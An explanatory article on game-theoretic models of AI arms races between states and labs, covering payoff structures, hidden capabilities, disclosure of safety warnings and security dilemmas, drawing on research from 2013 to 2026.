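# AI arms races as games of hidden information, randomised strategies and repeated play

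## The AI race as a game: players, payoffs and information

In an AI arms race, states or companies try to build the most capable AI systems before their rivals do. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), which far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. Strategists applied it to nuclear weapons early in the Cold War, and researchers have since applied it to AI.

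Public debate usually treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma played once, in which both sides race even though both would be better off if neither did. That conclusion depends on particular payoffs and on everyone knowing them. It can fail if the payoffs are slightly different or hidden.

### Four games from one table

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and payoffs, which are numbers that rank the outcomes for each player. Suppose two rivals, A and B, each choose once, at the same time, whether to race or hold back. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use the payoffs below to represent the view that a country should race. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

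| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, which makes it a dominant strategy, and B faces the same payoffs. So both race and get 2 each, when both could have had 3 by restraining. Mutual racing is also the only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium because either side could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by racing. This game is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised in 1950 at RAND, an American policy research institute.

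Only the order of the numbers matters here, though their sizes matter once a player has to weigh probabilities. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the order is wrong for AI, and they change it in steps. They first cut the payoff of mutual racing from 2 to 1, because haste raises the chance of losing control of an AI system, of catastrophic misuse and of preventive war. The game is still a dilemma, with a worse outcome if both sides race. Next they cut the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not get a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to dominate everyone else. Rivals can steal the model, sabotage data centres or stay close behind. Finally they raise the payoff of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation, and perhaps deterrence, could add to its benefits.

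The result is a stag hunt, also known as a trust dilemma. Restraint is now the best reply to restraint (5 against 3), and racing is the best reply to racing (1 against 0), so there are two equilibria. Both players prefer mutual restraint, but doubt about the other side keeps them from it.

The last step raises the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, which makes restraint the better response to a rival who restrains. If mutual restraint and racing alone were tied at 3, racing would never do worse than restraining and would do better if the rival raced, so a wary player would race. Part of the increase comes from benefits such as joint safety research and agreed rules, which two rivals do not get automatically by both holding back.

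Chicken is the game in which two drivers head straight at each other. The AI race takes this form when mutual racing is the worst outcome, worse even than losing. Suppose mutual racing has a payoff of 0 and restraining alone a payoff of 1, while racing alone stays at 4 and mutual restraint at 3. Each side then wants to race if the other gives way, and to give way if the other races. Someone who sees the AI race as chicken believes that one developer working alone could probably manage the danger, that two racing each other could not, and that living under a rival's AI is bad but survivable.

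Deadlock arises when both players prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives an example in which players choose safe or unsafe development in each round. The payoffs are 2.4 for being the only unsafe developer, 2 when both are unsafe, 1 when both are safe and 0.6 for being the only safe one. Each player does better by choosing unsafe development whatever the other does, and both prefer the result to mutual safety. These payoffs fit the view that faster AI is good for everybody and disaster is unlikely. In the full experiment, however, unsafe play also builds up a risk of losing everything at the end. Two players who are always safe expect 59 points each over the whole game, while two who are always unsafe each expect 68 multiplied by the chance of escaping that loss. The deadlock becomes a dilemma once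 the risk passes about 13 per cent, because two unsafe players then expect less than two safe ones.

Side by side, the payoffs to one player are:

| Game | Race alone | Neither races | Both race | Restrain alone | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Both race |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Neither races, or both do |
| Chicken | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | One races, the other restrains |
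| Deadlock | 2.4 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | Both race |

The choice of game therefore depends mostly on beliefs about the size of the prize, the disaster risk that everyone shares, and the harm of losing to the rival. If the prize is large, defeat is terrible and the shared risk is modest, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If the shared risk is large, the race is a stag hunt when one racer is enough to create that risk, and chicken when the second racer adds most of it. Different parts of the same competition may also be different games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

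### How recent one-shot models choose the payoffs

Some researchers derive the ordering of payoffs from quantities that a policymaker could argue about, rather than asserting it. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller amount *B*. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the other has a probability *x*, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose an amount *c*, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers.

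Accelerating against a baseline rival therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and a loss of *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain exceeds the loss, and a coordination game with the structure of a stag hunt if the loss exceeds the gain.

Some invented numbers illustrate the switch. Let *A* be 100, *B* 20 and *x* 0.3, so that the gain is 0.2 × 80 = 16. With *c* at 10, a country gets 66 if only it accelerates, 60 if neither does, 50 if both do and 34 if only it holds back, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With *c* at 20, the payoffs in the same order are 56, 60, 40 and 24, and mutual restraint is stable because a country that accelerates alone gets 56 instead of 60.

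Mutual acceleration is also stable in this model, however large *c* becomes, because the first country to accelerate is assumed to trigger the whole cost for both. A country that holds back against a racing rival therefore gains no safety. Abraham and colleagues dismiss chicken as unrealistic within their model for a related reason, but they also list the fixed cost among the model's limitations. If *c* is again 10 but a second accelerating country adds a further cost of 20, mutual acceleration gives each country a payoff of 30. That is less than the 34 a country gets from holding back alone, so the game becomes chicken.

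RAND's second paper on the subject, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), is more pessimistic. It begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which mutual cooperation brings the highest growth but the dominant policy is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and the option of a pre-emptive strike, and each addition makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds existential risks that accumulate and threaten both countries.

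*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the view that states must race. It examines when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. In its game, two states each choose to race or pause. Racing makes a win more likely, but a winner that raced has only an 85 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A winner that paused is certain to avoid it. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Both states lose *C* in a catastrophe, and *C* can be larger than 1.

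Take two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest (*W* = 1) where a small edge counts for a lot. A state that races against a pausing rival then wins about 82 per cent of the time. The formulas in the paper give three ranges:

- Below a *C* of about 1.6, only mutual racing is stable.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable, as in a stag hunt.
- Above about 8.9, only mutual pausing is stable, because a state does better to pause even if its rival races.

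Lowering *W* to 0.7 moves the two boundaries down to about 0.8 and 5.9. They also fall, to about 0.8 and 2.2, when lower decisiveness (how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning) makes the outcome of the race noisier. Believing that racing carries a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe instead of 15 has the opposite effect, and mutual pausing becomes stable only once *C* reaches about 2.9.

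Unequal rivals can reach an outcome that does not appear in the symmetric tables. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to win 88 per cent of the time when both make the same choice. For *C* between roughly 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses while the laggard races. The leader would gain little from haste and could lose a lot in a catastrophe, whereas the laggard has no real chance of winning unless it cuts corners. Roussel and colleagues call this case "Subversion".

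### What the two sides disagree about

In both the RAND report by Abraham and colleagues and the moratorium paper by Roussel and colleagues, racing is inevitable under some conditions and restraint can hold under others, depending on how large the shared disaster is relative to the prize. The papers differ on what a state gains by holding back when its rival does not. In the RAND report it gains nothing, because the harm occurs once anyone accelerates. In the moratorium paper the danger depends on how careful the winner is, so a careful state that still wins averts the disaster. The RAND report's assumption suits harms such as misuse and great-power instability, which a hasty runner-up can also cause. The moratorium paper's assumption suits a catastrophe caused by the first superintelligence.

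In Roussel and colleagues' model, a "moratorium" is closer to a slow, careful race than to a ban, because one state still reaches superintelligence safely and collects the prize after both have paused. A ban under which nobody collects the prize would need a separate payoff.

The case for racing is stronger than a payoff table alone suggests. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct it, supporters argue that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give whoever controls it a decisive advantage, that national security depends on who that is, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be. Some add that safety research needs frontier models to study, so slowing down would slow safety research too. Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful", a view that *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes and disputes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum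 do not claim that a country should hold back if its rival is certain to race. They reply that no rival is certain to race, and that a country that races makes its rival more likely to do the same.

By contrast, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind racing undermine the case for it. If ASI could overpower any military, then losing control of it threatens the survival of the state that built it, and rivals have reason to attack the project before it succeeds. They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. Yet one of their examples shows how a state that cares only about survival could still race. Suppose the state sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own ASI if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that its rival builds one if it abstains. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build. It would abstain if it put the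 rival's chance below 10 per cent. The payoffs are the same in both cases and only the state's belief about its rival differs, which is why they put so much weight on verification.

Nobody has measured *C*, so neither side can show which region the world is in. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' perception of the risk is rising, citing the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause, the declaration on AI risk that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the safety institutes that followed. These are signs that perceived risk is rising, but they don't show how high it is. Official policy has also moved in more than one direction; the White House titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. Roussel and colleagues themselves say that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited.

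### States or companies

In all the models so far, the players are countries. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments steer their companies, and Roussel and colleagues admit that a country consists of many actors who play their own games, such as elections. Economists more often make the companies the players, which changes how a disaster affects the players' payoffs. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms maximise profit, and a disaster matters to them only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, and they note that restraint would be easier if firms also counted society's losses.

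On the scale of Roussel and colleagues, a company that would earn zero profit in a disaster, but suffer no further loss, has a *C* of 0. In a winner-takes-all contest between equals, only racing is stable at that value. A government that counts its citizens' lives could have a far higher *C* for the same technology and the same odds. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

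Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models labs that each gain from arriving early but bear only part of the danger that their speed adds. Adding labs to the model makes each of them race harder. In an illustrative calibration, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months. A government can impose such a rule on companies under its law, but no authority can impose one on the United States and China, so this remedy may not be available in a model of states.

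### Hidden information, chance and time

A one-shot payoff table assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs, chooses one action without randomising and never meets the other again. Abraham and colleagues list private information and differing perceptions among the limitations of their report, and Roussel and colleagues name beliefs and timing. Game theorists have standard tools for these gaps.

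Information is incomplete when at least one player does not know something that determines the payoffs. If neither of two governments knows how likely a hastily built AGI is to escape control, their information is equally incomplete. Information is asymmetric when one player knows something relevant that another does not, as when a lab has seen its unreleased model's test scores and its competitor has not.

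A player's type is its private characteristics, such as its capability, costs or intentions. Suppose a country can be "cautious", with the stag-hunt payoffs above, or "driven", with those of the prisoner's dilemma. Each country knows its own type and has to guess the other's. Modellers usually give the players a common prior, a set of probabilities that all of them accept before anyone learns its own type. For example, both countries might agree that each is cautious with probability one half. This assumption is convenient but strong, since two governments may interpret the same evidence about AI quite differently.

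In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each type does the best it can given its beliefs about the other players' types. Driven countries always race. If cautious rivals restrain themselves, a cautious country facing an even chance of each type expects 2.5 from restraint (half of 5) and 2 from racing (half of 3 plus half of 1), so it restrains itself. If the chance that the rival is cautious is only one in five, it expects 1 from restraint and 1.4 from racing, so it races. Racing is the better choice whenever that chance is below one in three. Two cautious countries can therefore end up racing each other purely because each thinks the other is probably driven.

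Perfect Bayesian equilibrium extends this idea to games with several moves. Players act optimally at every point and, where it applies, use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to update their beliefs. If the odds are again even, and a cautious country accepts inspection of its data centres 90 per cent of the time and a driven one 30 per cent, an acceptance raises the probability that the country is cautious to 75 per cent, well above the tipping point. A refusal lowers it to 12.5 per cent. This is an equilibrium only if neither type could do better by changing how often it accepts. If a driven country lost nothing by being inspected, it would always accept, and acceptance would then be much weaker evidence of a country's type.

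A mixed strategy is a rule that picks among actions with set probabilities. In the game of chicken above, each lab racing with probability one half is an equilibrium, because neither lab can do better by changing only its own probability. Both labs race at once a quarter of the time, which is the worst outcome for both.

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice many times and can react to past play. Two labs play such a game if they decide every quarter whether to hold back a more dangerous model. Either could follow a trigger strategy, cooperating until it sees a violation and then punishing. The prospect of punishment can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma. Whether it does depends partly on the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to next round's payoff relative to this round's. With a discount factor of 0.9, a profit of 10 next quarter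 counts as 9 today, and the same profit two quarters away counts as 8.1. A chance that the contest will end reduces the weight of future payoffs in much the same way. If a lab sees a 10 per cent chance that AGI will arrive this quarter and finish the race, it has that much less reason to worry about punishment next quarter.

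## Models in which rivals hide how capable they are

In most of the games above, each side knows how strong its rival is. A real lab knows its own unreleased models but has to guess at everyone else's. The games below are used to study how this uncertainty affects the care each side takes, and whether removing it would make a race safer.

### A race that the best performer always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early formal model of a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *x*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ. It then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its performance is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest performance always wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes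 a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − η, where η is its enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. The larger the range of capabilities, μ, the more capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Abandoning all precautions gains a team one unit of performance, which matters little if capabilities differ by five units and a lot if they differ by half a unit.

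Armstrong and colleagues solve the game under three assumptions about what teams know. With two teams, the results are as follows.

- **Nobody knows any capability, even its own.** Both teams choose the same safety level, μ/(2η), up to the maximum of 1. A small cut in safety of size ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and each unit of that chance is worth η*s*. The cut also adds a risk of ε/2, because the team wins half the time anyway. The two sides balance at μ/(2η).
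- **Each team knows only its own capability.** Safety rises in proportion to capability and equals *x*/(1 + η), again up to 1. Strong teams can afford precautions, while weak ones gamble.
- **Everyone knows everything.** The gap between the teams, Δ, now decides how careful the leader can be. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can overtake only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − η)*s*. The laggard therefore has no reason to overtake as long as the leader's safety stays at or below Δ/η, and that is the level the leader picks.

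The risk of disaster with two teams then depends on information like this:

| | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity, wide range (η = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity, narrow range (η = 0.5, μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the top row, every addition to what the teams know makes disaster more likely. Bostrom calls this an information hazard, meaning harm from spreading true information. When capabilities are private, a reckless winner must be a weak team that faced an even weaker one, and the chance that both are weak falls as 1/μ². When capabilities are public, the teams only have to be close in capability, and the chance of that falls more slowly, as 1/μ. Secrecy is therefore safer when the range of capabilities is wide.

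The bottom row shows that secrecy is not always better. When the range of capabilities is narrow, a team that knows only its own capability is never strong enough to feel safe. If capabilities are public and enmity is modest, the weaker team gives up sooner, so the leader can take more care.

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in both rows, but it is hard to achieve. Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that AI researchers were close to this condition because they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. A lab that has built strong systems and tested them against its competitors' products knows much more.

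### Adding luck to the race

In that model the slightest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this. They keep the capabilities, safety levels and enmity, limit the race to two states, and let performance buy only a probability of winning. If the states' performances are *k*₁ and *k*₂, with *k* = *x* − *s* as before, state 1 wins with probability

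*P*₁ = exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)].

This rule is the logistic form of what economists call a contest success function, which turns effort or performance into a chance of winning. *m* is the race's decisiveness. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 gives a 60 per cent chance of winning at *m* = 4, 73 per cent at *m* = 10 and over 99 per cent at *m* = 50. As *m* grows without limit, the game becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

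Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers are searching a large space of ideas for one that works, and high when the new technology is a further version of an existing one. The race is decisive if better AI comes from applying a known method with more computing power, but luck plays a larger part if it needs a new idea.

State 1's expected payoff is *s*₁*P*₁ + (1 − η)*s*₂*P*₂, the value of winning safely plus the smaller value of a rival's safe win. When both capabilities are public, simple algebra gives the equilibrium. Suppose state 1 raises its safety slightly. Per unit of extra safety it gains *P*₁, because the precautions pay off only if it wins. Its chance of winning also falls by *mP*₁*P*₂, and each unit of lost chance costs it *s*₁ − (1 − η)*s*₂. Setting the gain equal to the loss and dividing by *P*₁ gives

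1 = *mP*₂[*s*₁ − (1 − η)*s*₂].

Equal rivals each win half the time and choose the same level of safety, so the condition reduces to *s* = 2/(*m*η), capped at 1, where *s* is safety, *m* is decisiveness and η is enmity. At *m* = 4 and η = 1, each state chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. Raising decisiveness to 10 cuts safety to 0.2 and increases the risk to 80 per cent. If decisiveness stays at 4 and enmity falls to 0.5, both states choose full safety.

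When one state is ahead, with *m* = 4 and η = 1 again, the condition becomes *s*₁ = 1/(*mP*₂) for the leader and *s*₂ = 1/(*mP*₁) for the laggard. If the leader wins 70 per cent of the time, its safety is 1/(4 × 0.3) = 0.833 and the laggard's is 1/(4 × 0.7) = 0.357. This requires a performance lead of ln(0.7/0.3)/4 = 0.212. The leader's capability must also cover its extra safety, so the capability gap is 0.212 + 0.833 − 0.357, or about 0.69. The winner's safety averages 0.7 × 0.833 + 0.3 × 0.357 = 0.69, so the risk is 31 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for equal rivals.

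The same conditions give the risk for other gaps and other levels of decisiveness, with enmity still at 1:

| Known capability gap | *m* = 4 | *m* = 10 | Best performer always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| 0.69 | 31% | 44% | 31% |
| 1.27 | 7% | 2% | 0% |

Greater decisiveness makes close races far more dangerous and lopsided ones slightly safer. In the middle row, the risk rises and then falls, because the leader in a very decisive race can use its lead to take more precautions without fearing an upset. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that when capabilities are unknown or private, risk always rises with decisiveness unless the risk is zero. When capabilities are public, they prove only that a perfectly decisive race is riskier than one that luck decides.

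### What happens when capabilities become known

Revealing capabilities therefore makes rivals compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut corners to get ahead if they learn that they are close. Whether disclosure helps on average depends on how often rivals are in each situation and how strongly they react.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public information is riskier than private information only when the race is decisive. In their simulation, with μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, this happens above a decisiveness of about 6. They explain that two states that know they are level compete over tiny margins, so the reward for cutting corners drops quickly once luck matters more, and both become more careful. A state that does not know its rival's capability cannot see how close the race is, so it adjusts more slowly, and a weak state keeps taking risks.

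The half of this finding that favours disclosure in less decisive races looks doubtful, because the published formula for private information fails a simple test. If every state has the same capability and all of them know it, the private and public cases should agree. At *m* = 4 and η = 1, both should give a safety level of 0.5, but the private formula gives (2 ln 2)/4, or about 0.35. That formula would be correct for a different game, in which a state's rival learns its own luck before choosing its safety level. The mistake overstates how reckless secretive states are, and it matters most when luck has the most influence on the race.

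The difference is big enough to reverse the result. At *m* = 4, η = 1 and μ = 1.44, the published formula puts the risk at about 40 per cent under private information and just over 37 per cent under public information. If the private case is solved with both states choosing before luck plays any part, its risk is only about 29 per cent. At *m* = 2, the corrected figures are about 4 per cent for private information and 6 per cent for public. With these values, disclosure raises the risk in noisy races too. The error disappears as the race becomes perfectly decisive, so it does not affect the results of Armstrong and colleagues. Their argument for openness when enmity is low and the range of capabilities is narrow is better supported than the argument based on low decisiveness.

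Emery-Xu and colleagues also illustrate the two effects with history. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States that the two countries were close, and the United States hurried its own satellite programme. But most countries accept that the nuclear powers are far ahead and do not try to catch up. Secrecy also had opposite effects in different cases. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race, but Soviet boasts about missiles, which Moscow never backed up, led the United States to build so many that by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

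These cases illustrate the argument but do not test it, because the authors chose one example for each combination of gap and secrecy. Some of the examples also fit badly. In the model, states with private information have accurate beliefs about the range of capabilities they might face. In the missile race, the United States believed it was behind when it was ahead, and its own air force's estimates had encouraged that belief. The episode is better evidence about the danger of deception than about secrecy itself.

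### When the loser can also cause a disaster

So far only the winner's precautions have mattered. A runner-up's AI could also escape control or help a terrorist, and a failed test could do damage before anyone wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore treat overall safety as a weighted average of the winner's safety, with weight γ between one half and 1, and the loser's, with weight 1 − γ.

For equal rivals with known capabilities, the equilibrium safety level becomes 2[γ + (1 − γ)(1 − η)]/(*m*η). At *m* = 4 and η = 1, it falls from 0.5 to 0.25 as γ goes from 1 to one half, and the risk rises from 50 to 75 per cent. Each state still bears the full performance loss from its own precautions, but they now provide only half of the safety it enjoys if it wins. This is the usual problem with public goods, which people undersupply because others share the benefit. When rivals differ in strength, the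 risk also rises because the loser's precautions now matter, and the loser is usually the weaker state, which had more reason to cut corners. In the paper's simulations, risk rose as the loser's share grew, whether capabilities were unknown, private or public.

One state's carelessness can also make another less careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues let states differ in how much they mind a disaster, and suggest that democracies mind more because they take greater care to limit casualties in war. In their model, a democracy chooses less safety against an autocracy than it would against another democracy. A careful state therefore adds less safety to the race than its preferences alone would suggest.

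### Labs that choose what to reveal

In both of these models, outside circumstances determine who knows what, but real labs decide what to publish. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) examines a lab that has found verifiable evidence that its AI is dangerous. A public warning lets others defend themselves, for example by fixing vulnerable software. But advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, so the warning also suggests that the lab is ahead, and a rival may respond by speeding up.

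In Ding's numerical example, 70 per cent of labs with such a finding are advanced. The rival loses 6 by accelerating but gains 10 if the lab is advanced, so it accelerates only if it puts the chance that the lab is advanced at 60 per cent or more. If the rival accelerates, an advanced lab loses 3 and any other lab loses 1, so advanced labs keep quiet more often. If a warning is worth 4 to the lab, before subtracting a reporting burden that varies between 0 and 12, then 18 per cent of advanced labs with a finding report it, and 28 per cent of the others do.

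The rival accelerates after 61 per cent of warnings. If it always accelerated, many more advanced labs would stay silent, and only 44 per cent of warnings would come from advanced labs, too small a share to make accelerating worthwhile. If it never accelerated, enough advanced labs would give warnings to make accelerating worthwhile again.

A subsidy for warnings can therefore backfire. When it raises the value of a warning from 4 to 7, a third of advanced labs and half of the others report, but every warning now leads the rival to accelerate. Accidents become more likely than if no lab could issue a warning, whereas at a value of 4 they were less likely. A confidential channel to defenders works better, even if it reaches fewer of them. With warnings again worth 4, adding such a channel cuts the share of public warnings that lead the rival to accelerate from 61 to 8 per cent and makes the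 reduction in accident risk more than six times as large.

Ding also shows that warnings always reduce accident risk if the lab's only reward for warning is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too. Such a lab warns only if it expects the defensive benefit to outweigh both the burden of reporting and the risk that rivals will chase it. The argument fails if the warning protects the lab's own customers while the faster race endangers somebody else.

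The example's numbers are invented, and real evidence is hard to interpret. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The announcement included test results, so competitors could see some of the model's capability without inferring it from the warning. Ding notes that public records cannot show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

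### How the number of rivals matters

Extra competitors usually make these races more dangerous, but each one adds less risk than the last. If *n* equal rivals know each other's capabilities, the safety level in the logistic model is *n*/[(*n* − 1)*m*η]. At *m* = 4 and η = 1, the risk is 50 per cent with two rivals and 69 per cent with five, and it stays below 75 per cent however many join.

When teams hide their capabilities, adding more teams can lower the risk instead of raising it. In the private-information case of Armstrong and colleagues' model, with enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 19 to 44 per cent when μ is 2, but lowers it from 3 to about 1 per cent when μ is 5. When μ is 5, only weak teams take chances, and the best of five teams is seldom weak. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend encouraging teams to merge, because dividing them would help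 only in special conditions.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar view of competition between firms with a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the same total is spread over more firms, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Above a critical market size in the model, firms race for an AGI with negative expected value. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it makes AGI safer on one side of that threshold and more dangerous on the other.

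An explanation of the paper from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three authors work, discusses its policy implications. When few firms compete, more resources can let each developer work on safety as well as speed, so limiting computing power might do harm. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A firm that can convincingly commit to a slower pace also leads its rivals to slow down, and a cautious public project could have the same effect. Without such a commitment, firms keep racing even when the expected value is negative, because leaving the race would not protect them from a catastrophe caused by another firm.

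### How far the assumptions carry

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, each side chooses its safety level once, so nobody can see a rival cutting corners and respond, or make a deal. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also study a single choice. In Fudenberg and Koh's own model, firms can react to each other, and restraint is harder to sustain when a rival's internal progress stays hidden for longer. The advantage of ignorance in a single race is therefore weak evidence about verification in a long one. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

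The models also assume that each side's capability is drawn independently. Leading AI labs buy similar chips, read the same papers and hire from each other, so a lab that makes a breakthrough has some reason to think its rival is close to one too. This weakens the case for secrecy, because if capabilities always moved together, each lab would know its rival's capability from its own and hiding it would have no effect. In the example with *m* = 4 and η = 1, the risk would then be 50 per cent with or without disclosure, compared with 29 per cent when capabilities are private and independent.

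A further assumption is that every unit of safety reduces performance by one unit. The size of this loss matters a great deal, because if it were only half a unit, equal rivals at *m* = 4 and η = 1 would choose full safety instead of 0.5. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives some support for such a trade-off, noting that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release new models has also given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools, which make AI systems behave as intended. Both may be right about different kinds of safety. Customers notice whether a model follows instructions, so competition rewards work on that, but they cannot easily see whether a lab has spent three more months looking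 for a rare and catastrophic failure.

Finally, the model assumes that both sides know how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues think decisiveness tends to rise as a technology matures, as it did during work on the atomic bomb. They also warn against hype about rapid, certain progress. In their model, if two equal rivals at *m* = 4 and η = 1 both mistakenly believe that *m* is 10, they cut their safety from 0.5 to 0.2. This raises the risk of disaster from 50 to 80 per cent, although each still wins only half the time.

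## Models in which rivals doubt each other's intentions

Hiding intentions usually makes a race more dangerous, though hiding capabilities can make it safer. A government that would gladly hold back may race if it cannot tell whether its rival would hold back too. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Weapons meant for defence look much like weapons meant for attack, so each side's precautions alarm the other. Most of the models below were originally about warships and nuclear weapons, and researchers have only recently adapted some of them to AI.

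### How a few aggressive governments can start a race

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, study two governments that decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. Building costs *c*. A government that builds alone gains *g*, and one that alone holds back loses *d*. The payoffs to one government are:

| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Build** | −*c* | *g* − *c* |
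| **Hold back** | −*d* | 0 |

Each government's type is its cost of building, *c*, which its rival cannot see. This cost includes money and the leader's other priorities, and a hidden benefit such as prestige lowers it. If *c* lies between *g* and *d*, the government has stag-hunt preferences and wants to match its rival. If *c* is below *g*, it builds regardless of what it expects the rival to do.

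Suppose a government thinks that its rival will build with probability *p*. It expects (1 − *p*)*g* − *c* from building and −*pd* from holding back, so it builds if

*c* ≤ (1 − *p*)*g* + *pd*.

The right-hand side is the same for every type, so governments with costs below a single cutoff build and the rest hold back. In equilibrium, *p* equals the share of types below the cutoff. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share below a cutoff *t* is also *t*. The condition becomes *t* = (1 − *t*)*g* + *td*, which gives *t* = *g*/(1 + *g* − *d*).

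Let the gain from building alone be 0.1, so that only 10 per cent of types would build whatever the rival did. The share that actually builds depends heavily on the loss from being the only one unarmed:

| Loss (*d*) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share that builds** | 17% | 33% | 50% | 100% |

Some governments that would otherwise hold back build because they fear their rival will. At a loss of 0.9, the 10 per cent that are natural builders make building worthwhile for every type with a cost up to 0.18. Expecting those types to build raises the cutoff to 0.244, then to about 0.295. Each extra percentage point of expected builders leads another 0.8 of a point to build, and the process stops at 50 per cent. At a loss of 1, each extra point leads another 0.9 of a point to build, and the process continues until everyone is building. Yet 90 per cent of these governments would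 have held back if they had been sure that their rival would too.

Making natural builders rarer does not always reduce the share of types that builds. If the gain is only 0.01, 1 per cent of types are natural builders. The share that builds then falls to 9 per cent when the loss is 0.9, but everyone still builds when the loss is 1.

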